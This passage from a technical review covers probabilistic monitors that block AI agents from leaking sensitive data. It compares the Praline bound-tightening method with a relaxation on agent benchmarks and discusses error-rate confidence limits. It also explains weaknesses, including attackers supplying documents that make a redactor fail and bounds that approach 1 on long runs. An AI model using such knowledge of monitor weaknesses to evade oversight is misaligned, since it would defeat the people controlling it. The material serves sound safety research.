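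A direct calculation still involves rounding. Jansson and colleagues use interval arithmetic to prove a lower limit on the eigenvalue, and the software package VSDP (2020) accounts for all rounding errors when it computes bounds for semidefinite programs. With a correction like this, the monitor's limit would be sound even if the solver had stopped early.

### How Praline tightens its bounds

Praline also starts with a loose outer bound, but lowers it differently. It uses a solver to check whether any distribution that fits the known facts gives a probability in a narrow band just below the current bound. If the solver proves none exists, Praline lowers the bound to the bottom of the band and repeats the check. Once the solver finds such a distribution, Praline narrows down the maximum by halving the remaining interval. The final bound is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at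 most a chosen δ.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two routes through a network lead to the same node and share a link. Some of the other links are correlated in ways that are only partly known. With no assumption about dependence, the probability that at least one route is open is at most 0.54. Praline infers that the two routes are positively correlated, which lowers the bound to 0.467. Its search, with δ = 0.05, then lowers the bound to 0.417. The true maximum is about 0.413.

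Stopping Praline early makes its bound looser but not unsound, because Praline tightens the bound only after proving that no distribution lies in the band. This assumes that the solver's answers are correct. When the correlated groups of facts are very large, Praline no longer guarantees a result within δ of the exact answer, but its outer bound still holds. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and compared the results with exact answers on 12 of their 30 benchmarks. The upper bounds were too high by 0.0018 on average and by 0.0094 at most.

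Praline's weakness is that it is slow. It took about 24 minutes on the largest benchmark, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave each method only 15 seconds. When Praline ran out of time, it returned a loose bound, so some of its blocks were unnecessary. On Intercode, between 97% and 98% of its blocks were justified.

| Benchmark | Praline, average time | Relaxation, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
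| ATBench | 7.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Side-channel analysis | 0.3 s | 1.9 s |

The third benchmark consists of six tasks from Wang and colleagues' own tests, which look for ways that cryptographic software can leak secrets through a processor's power use. Praline was faster on these tasks because the added correlation constraints slowed the relaxation. Neither method made errors, but the answers used to check them came from running Praline without a time limit, so this is a weak test of Praline. The speed comparison is also limited because Solko-Breslin and colleagues ran Praline with different solvers from the ones its developers used.

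### Where the error rates come from

Even an exact upper probability depends on the ranges that the engineer enters. For a tool such as a redactor, Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing it on representative documents, counting the failures and computing a one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability. If a tool has no failures in 100 independent trials, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3.0%, at 95% confidence. The monitor treats this limit as certain, so the monitor's result also holds only with a stated confidence.

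Confidence that all the limits hold falls as the number of tools grows. If an engineer sets ten limits at 95% confidence each, the probability that all ten hold is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. For 95% confidence in all ten, each limit needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the limit from 3.0% to 5.2%.

Such a limit also describes the tool's average performance on documents like those in the test. An attacker who controls the documents may supply ones on which the tool fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow attackers to influence what the agent reads, but assume they cannot influence how often the tools fail. This is a strong assumption for an agent that reads files from strangers. If an attacker could make the redaction in the example fail every time, the upper probability of a leak would rise from 0.30 to 1.

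The rules for each command can be wrong too. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to model some Intercode commands by hand because what those commands do depends on the other commands they run. Agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. If a rule leaves out a way for data to reach the outgoing file, the limit may be too low however well the program computes it.

### Why the limit approaches 1 on long runs

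Small risks add up when the dependence between them is unknown. Suppose an agent combines 20 files, each with a probability of at most 0.05 of being sensitive. The events could be mutually exclusive, so the upper probability that at least one file is sensitive is 20 × 0.05 = 1. It would be 0.64 if the files were independent and 0.05 if they were always sensitive together. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor would block the agent from sending the combined file once it included a fifth file.

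Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that it comes from the lack of information about dependence, not from the relaxation. A better solver would not help, because 1 is the exact upper probability in this example. The relaxation can worsen the problem, though, as it did when the agent combined a file with its own copy. The tests on Intercode and ATBench provide little evidence about long runs, since they left out the larger ones.

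A monitor could ask a person to approve an action when its upper bound on the risk of harm is too high or takes too long to calculate. But people who get many requests may start approving them without looking. More accurate error rates would delay this problem, and evidence about how the errors depend on each other could reduce it much more.
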